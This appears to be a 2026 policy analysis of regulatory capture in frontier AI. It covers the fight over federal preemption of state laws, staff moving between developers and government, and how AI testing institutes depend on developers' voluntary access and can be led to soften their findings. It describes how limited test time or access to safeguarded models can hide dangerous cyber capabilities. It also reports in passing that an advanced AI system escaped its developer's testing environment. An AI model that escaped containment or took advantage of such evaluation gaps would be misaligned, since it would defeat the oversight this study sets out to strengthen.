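| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Federal rules replace laws on developing AI models | Sponsors revised it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Narrower replacement, with federal audits and reporting | Not enacted |

The House passed the ten-year ban on state AI regulation by 215 votes to 214 as part of a much larger bill, IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports. The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill. OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 to shield developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, calling it too blunt while Congress had no federal standard to replace state laws.

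The margin of the Senate vote makes industry look weaker than it was, because many senators joined the majority only after a compromise had collapsed. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the ban, blames its defeat on serious drafting flaws and the difficulty of fitting it into a budget bill. A bill without those problems might have won more votes. Governors, state attorneys general and state legislators of both parties had also objected to the ban, according to Senator Markey's office.

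Some support for the ban came from legislators' own views. Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) quotes Republican congressman Jay Obernolte arguing that the Constitution gives Congress responsibility for interstate commerce. He also cited support from Colorado's Democratic governor. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, replied that lobbying had stopped Congress from enacting any of the proposals a bipartisan task force had spent two years preparing. Her account fits the advantage that opponents of new laws generally have in Congress, but she would need evidence about particular proposals to prove it.

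The second attempt had stronger backing. Major developers supported a federal standard, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, led a late push to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the push was partly meant to stop emerging rules in California and New York. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) notes that the proposal offered no federal regulation in return. Republican leaders left it out of the bill.

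Opponents of preemption also had money. An Ars Technica article, reposted as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, describes a $150 million lobbying fight in which donors concerned about AI safety paid for much of the campaign to protect state laws. The defeat of preemption therefore resulted partly from a contest between wealthy groups, though the states also had many supporters with no stake in AI.

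President Trump tried to achieve part of the same result by executive order in December 2025. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and told officials to prepare recommendations for Congress, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. A president cannot repeal state laws, so companies still had to follow them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the White House was negotiating with Congress, offering to support bills on children's online safety and deepfakes in return for preemption.

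### When preemption came with safeguards

Also in June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that offered federal safeguards in exchange for preemption. By then Illinois legislators had also passed a frontier safety bill. The draft would have moved the frontier rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. State attorneys general could still have enforced the new federal standards, according to a document from Trahan's office described by ArcaMax. The draft would also have preempted a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

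The draft offered a very different bargain from the 2025 ban. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the draft's private audits as arguably stronger than the existing state rules, though no federal agency would have approved models before release. Preempting a weak state law with a stronger federal one could benefit the public as well as save companies money. If so, it would not meet the first part of the test for capture. The loss of the training-data law is harder to defend, because no equivalent protection seems to have been offered in its place.

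Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan's office wrote in *What They're Saying* that it narrowed preemption and strengthened audits and incident reporting. Whitford (2026) reported in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* that it would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model's deployment in an emergency. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill.

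These changes happened while AI companies were spending record sums on lobbying, which is evidence against the idea that more spending simply produces weaker bills. Public attention probably helped. In a statement introducing the bill, one sponsor pointed out that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week (Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*).

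Trahan's office selected the supportive statements it released, and several of the groups quoted still wanted changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute warned that states should keep their laws until the federal replacements are ready. Without that protection, a developer could support a strong bill, wait for it to cancel state rules, and then lobby the Commerce Department to delay the federal ones, leaving the public with neither set of safeguards during the delay.

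By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Party leadership was one obstacle. The Miami Herald reported that in June the Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, had said he would look to the committee chairman rather than Obernolte for AI legislation, while a House Democrat was preparing a separate plan for his own party's leaders.

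Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) points out that any new bill must still survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. A Democratic Congress is also unlikely to accept preemption without safeguards, so each side needs something from the other. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to remain a patchwork even though a federal standard has become possible.

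### Which provisions survived

California, New York and the European Union regulated frontier developers despite industry opposition. Opponents had more success in removing particular clauses, often those that would have let someone other than the developer decide whether a model was safe.

| Power over developers | California and New York | European Union | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
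| Reports of serious incidents | Kept | Kept | Included |
| Outside checks on safety | No general audit duty | Evaluation with exceptions | Audits of the largest developers |
| Power to stop a dangerous release | Removed or vetoed | Commission can require withdrawal | Emergency suspension |

This pattern fits weakening capture better than entry-barrier capture. The revenue thresholds in California and New York spare small companies from the main duties, whereas a developer hoping to burden new rivals would want those duties to apply to them. The largest companies also kept control over most safety decisions. They must explain their plans, but the two state laws give officials little power to demand better ones.

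Legislators could have produced the same pattern without being captured. Disclosure is cheap, easy to write into law and acceptable to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. A release ban requires the state to judge a model's risks, which few state officials have the expertise to do. The European Union and the FRONTIER Act show that stronger powers are politically possible, but the EU is a much larger government and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

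Company records could help distinguish these explanations, for instance by showing whether developers told legislators that outside audits were impractical while their own staff considered them useful and affordable.

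## Movement of staff between AI developers and government

Companies that lobby governments often hire former government staff, and governments recruit from the companies they regulate. This movement of staff could weaken or improve regulation.

An official at an AI testing body who hopes to work for a developer might treat the company's models leniently to win its favour. Economists call this rent-seeking, and the promise of a job then works like the hidden benefits in Laffont and Tirole's model. Under the human capital hypothesis, she might instead be especially strict to show her skill, because the developer may prefer to hire whoever is best at finding faults.

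People disagree in a similar way about recruits from industry, who may trust old colleagues too readily or may know exactly where those colleagues tend to cut corners.

### What former officials sell

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when the senator left office, and that their revenue stayed down. The drop was larger when the senator was more senior. An earlier summary, *The Power of K Street*, put the typical loss at $177,000 a year and found that it lasted at least three years. Lobbyists who used to work in government often say that clients pay for their knowledge of policy, not their contacts. But a lobbyist knows as much after the senator leaves as before, so the drop suggests that clients were paying at least partly for the contact.

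Clients were therefore paying for access as well as knowledge. The study doesn't show that the access changed any law. It also covers political staff, who don't inspect companies or judge their products.

### Whether officials favour future employers

The strongest evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them. Many examiners later join the law firms that file applications. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms.

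An examiner might be generous to every firm, or a firm might file unusually good applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann accounted for both possibilities by comparing each examiner's decisions across firms and each firm's results across examiners. The patent office also assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners can't pick easy cases from firms they like.

Examiners were also more lenient to firms in the same postal district as their future employer, perhaps because they hoped to work at those firms too. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Later inventors cited the favoured patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests the examiners had lowered their standards. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that such favouritism does not require an explicit deal between examiners and firms.

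Research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, supports the human capital hypothesis. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases. About 31% of them left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher while in government. Compared with joining a typical firm, joining one that did well above the average amount of SEC work was associated with 28% higher damages in the lawyer's earlier SEC cases, and with more criminal proceedings and more charges against chief executives.

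The study by deHaan and colleagues covers only cases the SEC filed, so it would miss a lawyer who did a company a favour by never charging it. It found some signs of leniency, on a few measures, among lawyers who worked in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used online CVs to follow about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, whereas the opposite would be expected if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. The researchers suggest that regulators learn complicated rules in busy periods and then sell that knowledge. They acknowledge that total flows of staff can't rule out favours by individual regulators.

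Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, measured officials' interest in outside jobs while they were still in government. US law bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave, but only if they earned above a certain salary. In 35 agencies, more officials than expected earned just below that limit. The researchers estimate that 31% of staff in the affected agencies kept their pay below it, giving up about $11,000 a year on average. The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and its staff began clustering below the limit only after the exemption ended.

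This is good evidence that officials care about later jobs. Agencies with such clusters also issued fewer and cheaper rules, which is consistent with rent-seeking, but those agencies differ from others in many ways that could explain the pattern.

### Why the findings differ

Much depends on whether researchers can see how an official treats a particular future employer, and only the patent study had the data to show this. The SEC study measured how tough lawyers were on defendants in general, so it could miss a lawyer who was tough on most defendants but spared a few. The banking study has no data on individual decisions.

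SEC lawyers also have more to gain from being strict than patent examiners do. Opposing lawyers can see how well an SEC lawyer performs, and a firm that defends clients in SEC cases has good reason to hire someone who wins them. A patent examiner's supervisors mostly approve decisions with little scrutiny, and the law firm on the other side wants a patent for its client.

The prospect of a job at an AI developer could make a government tester either stricter or more lenient. Developers need people who can find dangerous faults, so a tester who finds one has shown a skill they will pay for. But there are only a few developers, and the one that might hire her is often the one whose model she is testing. If her results stay confidential, other employers can't see how good she is. Publishing test results with the testers' names would make strictness more rewarding.

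### What recruits from industry bring

Accountants who review company filings for the SEC often come from the four big accounting firms. Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, studied more than 19,000 reviews by over 250 of these accountants. Among filings that companies later had to correct, review teams were about 30% less likely to catch the error when a member had worked for the firm that audited the company.

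These reviewers were checking the work of a former employer's client, and the effect still appeared. It faded over time but could last several years, while the SEC restricted such reviews only in an accountant's first year. In a McCombs School of Business article, *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, the researchers suggest that professional loyalties may outlast the usual one- or two-year limits.

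Other evidence is more favourable. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between SEC lawyers who came from private law firms and other SEC lawyers, though that part of their data was small. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) reports that senior federal regulators who have moved between government and business enforce rules more strictly than those who haven't. This doesn't prove that business experience makes regulators stricter, because agencies might choose people with that experience for their toughest jobs.

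Few people outside the developers have worked on the most capable models, so a frontier testing body can hardly avoid the problem by refusing recruits from industry. It can instead keep former employees away from their old company's models for more than a year, or pair them with colleagues who never worked there.

### The gap in pay

In 2025 the UK's testing body, the AI Security Institute, advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. The ordinary US federal pay scale went up to about $195,000, including supplements for expensive cities. Anthropic was offering research engineers more than $300,000 in salary alone.

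Shares make the gap far larger. By the highest estimate Cameron cites, about half of Anthropic's employees hold more than $10 million each. An official on the top federal salary would need 51 years to earn that much before tax. People who join Anthropic now can't expect the same gains, because the company is already worth more than a trillion dollars, but they still receive shares that a government can't match.

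Even a modest pay gap between government and industry can matter, as the patent office shows. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while patent lawyers may start at up to $160,000. Higher industry pay also makes it more valuable for officials to demonstrate skill, so favouritism in AI would not necessarily be many times stronger. The gap does make it hard to keep good people. Lucca and colleagues found that better-educated bank regulators left sooner, and that the share of new regulators who stayed at least three years fell from 88% to 64% over two decades.

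### Who has moved

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while keeping his role at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. The White House gave him ethics waivers to work on both subjects, stating that he and the firm had sold or were selling most of the holdings that could cause a conflict of interest. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, accuses him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of steering policy to the industry's benefit. Sacks's spokeswoman has denied any conflict and said that government service cost him money.

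Sacks favours light regulation. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he dismissed growing fears of harm from AI as a "panic". But Trump also wants light regulation and may have chosen him because they agreed. To show that his investments affected policy, a critic would need to identify a decision that he would probably have made differently without them.

Sriram Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders later helped fund Leading the Future. He helped shape the administration's AI action plan. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that he would leave at the end of June to start an outside institution for AI policy. If AI companies or investors fund the institution, his government experience could serve their interests without his registering as a lobbyist.

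Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. He then became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in the company, a move that Birhane and colleagues cite as an example of the revolving door. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives criticised the EU's draft AI Act, and that autumn the French government pressed for lighter rules on general-purpose models. His contacts may have influenced the government's position, but France also wanted a national competitor to the American developers. President Emmanuel Macron argued that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce.

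The testing bodies have exchanged staff with developers too. Paul Christiano, who once led a safety team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic the following year. The UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, also from OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, but not whether anyone made a test easier. Checking for that would require comparing how each person treated different companies' models, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patent examiners and the firms whose applications they reviewed.

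### Rules on conflicts of interest

US law restricts officials during and after government service. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* and PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions* describe the main rules.

| US rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Financial conflicts | Officials stay out of matters that affect their own investments | The government can grant waivers |
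| Job negotiations | Officials step aside from matters involving a company while discussing a job with it | Officials may hope for a job long before talks begin |
| Lifetime ban | Former officials never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled | They may advise the company behind the scenes |
| One-year ban | Former senior officials don't contact their old agency to influence it | It covers only highly paid officials |

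The one-year ban on contacting a former agency on a new employer's behalf would not cover most government AI testers. Kalmenovitz and colleagues explain that it applies when basic pay, without bonuses or local supplements, reaches 86.5% of a senior government salary, or about $195,000 in 2025. Basic pay on the ordinary federal scale stopped at about $163,000. Even a senior official subject to the ban could start work at a developer the day after leaving government.

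A waiver lets an official work on a matter despite a financial interest in it, usually because a superior has judged the interest too small to affect the official's work, and the public has to trust that judgement. Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (2026) reported that the government had allowed an SEC investigator to hold shares in companies under investigation. The published document hid the investigator's name, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the cases involved.

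Officials can also remove a conflict of interest by selling the investment that creates it. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies building large AI models when he became chair of the taskforce that preceded the UK institute.

British ministers and senior officials must seek advice on new jobs for up to two years after leaving government, and normally may not lobby it during that time. Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 and said he would give his pay to charity. The committee that advised on such jobs told him not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office, a limit that ended in July 2026. The committee could not enforce its advice. The government abolished it in October 2025 and gave its work to two other bodies.

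### Whether cooling-off periods work

Cooling-off periods keep people out of lobbying while they last. In *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) compared American states that introduced laws requiring these periods at different times. The laws cut the share of state legislators who became lobbyists within a year of leaving office from 6.1% to about 2.2%.

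It is less clear that revolving-door laws improve policy. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, studied the state commissions that regulate electricity prices. If the laws made commissioners less friendly to power companies, prices should have fallen. Industrial prices dipped, but only for a few years, and prices for households and shops didn't change. Giulia Brancaccio and Karam Kang, whose work Fisman and colleagues describe, found a more encouraging result. When states restricted the jobs that officials who issue municipal bonds could take after leaving office, the bonds became simpler, which suggests that the banks selling them had lost influence.

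The laws can also put people off public service. Fisman and colleagues estimate that the laws reduced the number of new candidates for state legislatures by about 15%, and that moderates and independents were the most likely to stay away. The share of candidates who stood unopposed rose by 9 percentage points, from 31%. Law and Long (2011) found that utility commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise and served shorter terms.

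In *Jumping Without Parachutes*, Gamalerio and Trombetta (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that cooling-off laws mainly deter less qualified candidates. Fisman and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because the jobs differ. The Italian study concerned local politicians for whom a post in a state-owned company may be the best option after office, whereas American lobbying firms seek out able people who could earn well elsewhere. AI testers are more like the people those firms seek, so a strict rule would probably deter some of the best of them.

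How much a rule deters recruits also depends on what it forbids. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate, using a model based on their data, that abolishing the federal one-year ban on contact would raise recruitment by only 0.1% and leniency towards industry by 1.3%. Both effects are small, but on these figures the ban is worth keeping. Extending it to AI testers would probably deter few of them, since most don't want to be lobbyists. For the same reason, it would do little to stop them favouring a future employer. A ban on working for any developer would tackle that incentive directly, but many testers might never join because it would shut them out of the jobs where their skills are worth most.

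### An evaluator with unsold shares

Suppose an engineer leaves Anthropic for the US government's AI testing centre and keeps her Anthropic shares, worth about $10 million. She then finds a dangerous fault in the company's next model. Publishing it would lower the share price by 1%, so she would lose $100,000, about half of the top federal salary.

The law on financial conflicts should keep her off that test unless she gets a waiver. But her shares also give her a stake in tests of other companies' models. If reporting a fault in an OpenAI model sent customers to Anthropic and raised its share price by 1%, she would gain $100,000, so she might be tempted to exaggerate a minor problem. An ethics lawyer might therefore have to keep her off tests of the main rivals' models too. That would leave her with little to do at a body that tests only a few companies' models.

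Selling the shares is a better solution. When the US government requires an official to sell, she can postpone the tax on her gains by putting the money into government bonds or broad investment funds. But if her shares are still restricted after Anthropic's flotation, she may have to wait months to sell them and stay off the affected tests until then.

She could also forfeit shares by joining the government, because developers usually hand them over gradually to staff who stay. If she was due to receive another $5 million worth, she would lose the equivalent of more than 25 years' pay at the top federal salary. Ethics rules can't remove that loss, and it may stop her from applying.

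After she has sold all her shares, she may still hope to return to Anthropic. Suppose a job there would pay $1 million a year more than her best alternative, and publishing the fault would lower her chance of getting it by ten percentage points. She would then lose an expected $100,000 for every year she would have stayed, as much as she stood to lose on her shares. A rival might want to hire her for finding the fault, but only if it knows she found it.

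## How exposed AI safety institutes are

Evaluators who have sold their shares in a developer and don't want a job in industry still depend on it, because they can only test what it lets them see. The American and British institutes have no power to demand a model before its release. Developers give them access, usually for a short time and on terms the developers have helped set.

### How a pre-release test proceeds

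A test begins with an agreement between the institute and the developer. The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and renegotiated them to fit directives from the commerce secretary. Before signing, a developer can refuse to take part, leave out some of its models, or ask for restrictions on what the testers may publish.

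The developer then provides a version of the model, and its choice affects what testers can learn. Public versions have safeguards that block dangerous requests, so a tester who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model lacks the ability to help. Finding out what it could do for someone who got around the safeguards requires a version without them. The American and British institutes had such versions of leading US models for a comparison in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A developer could instead offer only the public version, or an unfinished one that it keeps improving after the test.

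A short deadline can also make a dangerous model look safe, even if no one hides anything. One test in that comparison simulates an attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a tester with time for only three attempts would see no success 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The way a company hosts its model can also limit what testers learn. Because of Moonshot's hosting setup, the institutes ran only some of their usual tests and estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks.

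Testers normally take their findings to the developer first, which is sensible because the developer can fix a fault before criminals hear of it. But the developer can dispute the method or argue that the fault is minor, using internal data that the testers can't check. In the United States, it can also ignore the findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

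Some findings appear in the institute's own report, and some stay private. The rest appear only in the developer's system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. The developer chooses the card's wording and decides what to leave out.

### Reasons not to offend

An institute that depends on voluntary access may soften its findings even if its staff care only about the public. Let F be the public value of publishing a finding, V the value of future access to that developer's models, and q the amount by which publishing raises the chance of losing that access. The institute should publish only if

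F > q × V

Suppose an institute hopes to test ten more models from the same developer, and publishing a finding would raise the chance of losing access by 20 percentage points. Publishing would then lose it two future tests on average. If those two tests are worth more than the finding, staying quiet serves the public better. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm gives an official hidden benefits in return for silence. Penalties for bribery would not help here, because the official stays quiet without the developer offering or threatening anything.

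The developer also benefits from the arrangement, because it can tell customers and legislators that government experts have examined its models. Withdrawing just after a bad result would look like concealment, so a developer is unlikely to do so openly. It could more easily answer questions slowly or shorten the next test by a week, and outsiders would probably never know.

Testers may also come to see risks as developers do. James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and his chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book uses it to explain some of the failures of American financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. He suggests that regulators are more likely to accept the views of people they regard as part of their own group, people with higher status, and people they know socially. These influences matter most when a problem is complicated and the evidence doesn't settle it.

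All three are likely in AI testing. Testers and developers' safety staff belong to the same small research field, and many have been colleagues. Developers have most of the prestige, because they build the systems that everyone else studies. A tester might therefore accept a developer's view of which risks count without noticing that other views are possible.

The institutes' priorities resemble those of industry. The American centre's official description, NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, sets its focus as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Developers' safety frameworks concentrate on much the same risks. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, it announced a partnership with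 Anthropic on using AI in public services.

But these dangers are severe and relatively easy to test for, and in Britain it was ministers who announced the narrower focus. Researchers could get better evidence of cultural capture by showing testers the same results with and without the developer's name and checking whether their ratings change. They could also compare testers who used to work for a developer with other testers, as Kubic and colleagues did with accountants at the SEC.

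### Three bodies compared

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger legal backing than the two national institutes.

| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own; a unit of NIST | No statute; part of the science and technology department | Commission decision of 2024; enforces the AI Act |
| Budget and source | $10 million a year from Congress, plus a $10 million government loan over two years | Roughly $80–90 million a year from government | EU budget, through the Commission |
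| Power to compel access | None | None | Commission can order access and fine a developer that refuses |
| Right to publish | No guarantee | No guarantee, but publishes selected results | May publish, but must protect trade secrets |
| Head | Administration appoints and can remove | Government appoints; no statutory protection | Commission appoints one of its own officials |
| Conflict rules | Federal law on investments and later jobs | Civil service rules on interests and later jobs | EU staff rules; officials must declare new jobs for two years after leaving |

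The British figure is an estimate based on two comparisons. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says the American centre's $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer includes half of the loan, for an American total of $15 million, and says the British institute has almost six times that amount and more than three times the staff.

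With a small budget, the centre may not be able to afford enough engineers to design its own tests, and would then have to rely more on what developers tell it. Politicians also control both national institutes' funding and could cut it to punish an unwelcome finding.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. It can demand documents, order a developer to provide access to a model or its source code, and appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its annual turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. A developer therefore can't simply withdraw after a bad result, so withdrawal is much less likely than in Britain or the United States.

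The Commission evaluates models to check whether a developer complies with the AI Act or to investigate a serious risk, which is a different purpose from that of the voluntary tests. It does not have to test each model before release, and developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. Enforcement began only a few months ago, so the office has little record to judge.

All three bodies also belong to organisations that want AI companies to succeed. The EU office promotes European AI as well as enforcing the act, and the British institute sits in a department responsible for growth in the technology sector. The American centre's mandate goes furthest in supporting industry. NIST describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government and tells it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. In official slides from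 March 2026, NIST (2026) lists support for AI adoption throughout the US economy first among the centre's focus areas.

A tester who is also supposed to promote a product has a reason to avoid harsh findings about it. Yet it would be hard to call such leniency a departure from the centre's purpose. Daniel Carpenter's benchmark for capture compares an agency's conduct with the intent of its statute, and Congress has never passed a statute for the centre. The administration sets the centre's purpose and can change it.

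### What happened to the American centre in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April. Transformer reports that the White House removed him after four days, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

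In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to allow the research to be published where possible. He also noted that a new executive order had told other agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

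The halt was not complete. On 17 July the centre published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that the Chinese model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. Six days later the centre published its joint report with Britain on Kimi K3. In an August letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. In its AI action plan, the administration had told the centre to study these subjects and publish its findings as appropriate.

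Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, when he had been in the job for about three months. His departure left the centre without permanent leadership while Washington was rethinking its approach to frontier models, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Collins (2026) reports in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody gave a reason. Khanna writes in one part of the letter that Fall resigned and in another that, according to public reporting, the White House ousted him. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

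In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

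The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would temporarily run the office Cairncross had led. Clayton was already director of national intelligence and had become the president's AI czar in October.

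The centre has kept working. In early December, NIST was inviting comments on the centre's draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's performance, and had published its advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. But the centre's list of recent news included no model assessment after the one of Kimi K3 in July.

### Capture, political control or secrecy

Most of these events look like political control. The White House removed one director, stopped reports and planned to bring senior staff under its own supervision. A body captured by the industry as a whole would also be unlikely to act out of hostility to Anthropic, though Anthropic's rivals may have welcomed the result.

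OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted the centre underfunded, although a respected federal tester could also help the company argue that states don't need their own AI rules.

Capture remains possible because the halt suits American developers, whose faults no longer appear in the centre's reports. Some critics told the Associated Press that the centre might now mute its findings in deference to industry. Business leaders also had access to the president. Several were among those competing to influence his decisions about Anthropic's models in June, according to Transformer, whose main funder also pays for work on AI safety. In Transformer's account, the centre played only a minor part. If a developer had persuaded the White House to stop the reports, the case would combine capture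 with political control.

A third explanation is that officials had legitimate reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how well a model can hack might help criminals, and the executive order made hacking tests classified. The July reports weaken this explanation, since both discussed the hacking abilities of Chinese models that anyone could download or would soon be able to. But they don't refute it, because officials may have wanted to warn companies about models that no government could recall.

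The centre also risks least when it criticises Chinese models. Moonshot and Z.ai have no testing agreement that they could end, and their weights are public, so q is close to zero. The centre's other reports on individual models since late 2025 include NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* and a study of DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese models. This pattern is consistent with the centre fearing the loss of access to American models, but also with the government wanting to promote American technology. It also suits American developers commercially.

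The withheld reports would help distinguish between these explanations. Secrecy is the most plausible if they contain working instructions for attacks, but much less plausible if they contain embarrassing but harmless findings about weak safeguards. Investigators would also need to know who asked for the halt, and whether any developer had objected to a draft or discussed publication with the White House in the weeks before June.

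CAISI's treatment of different developers would also help distinguish political control from capture by the whole industry. Under political control, findings about Anthropic should come out more readily than findings about companies the president likes, whereas industry capture would protect Anthropic too. Britain is a useful comparison because its institute tests many of the same models. Suppose it published a finding about an American model that CAISI also had but withheld. If the developer's agreements with the two institutes had similar terms, a decision in Washington would be a more likely cause than those terms.

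### Whether either institute has stood up to a developer

Access is the easiest of these relationships to check, and the early record is poor. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most had not yet given the British institute this access. Developers blamed practical difficulties, and several later took part, but they had decided for themselves when to act on the agreement.

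Published findings are harder to interpret. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises what the British institute reported about Anthropic's model in spring 2026. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish the 32-step network attack, in three of ten attempts. These results are alarming, but they are also good publicity for the model's capabilities, so Anthropic had less reason to object to them than to a report that its safeguards were easy to defeat.

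The institute does find such weaknesses. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered, and none from the American centre. Both companies chose to publish them. The joint report on Kimi K3 was blunter, and there was no agreement with that model's developer to protect. It states that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but in its text it refers to the best American models only as a group.

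An institute would give stronger evidence of independence by publishing a damaging finding about a partner's safeguards despite the partner's objection. No well-documented case exists. Outsiders can't tell whether the institutes have never faced such a dispute or have settled each one privately.

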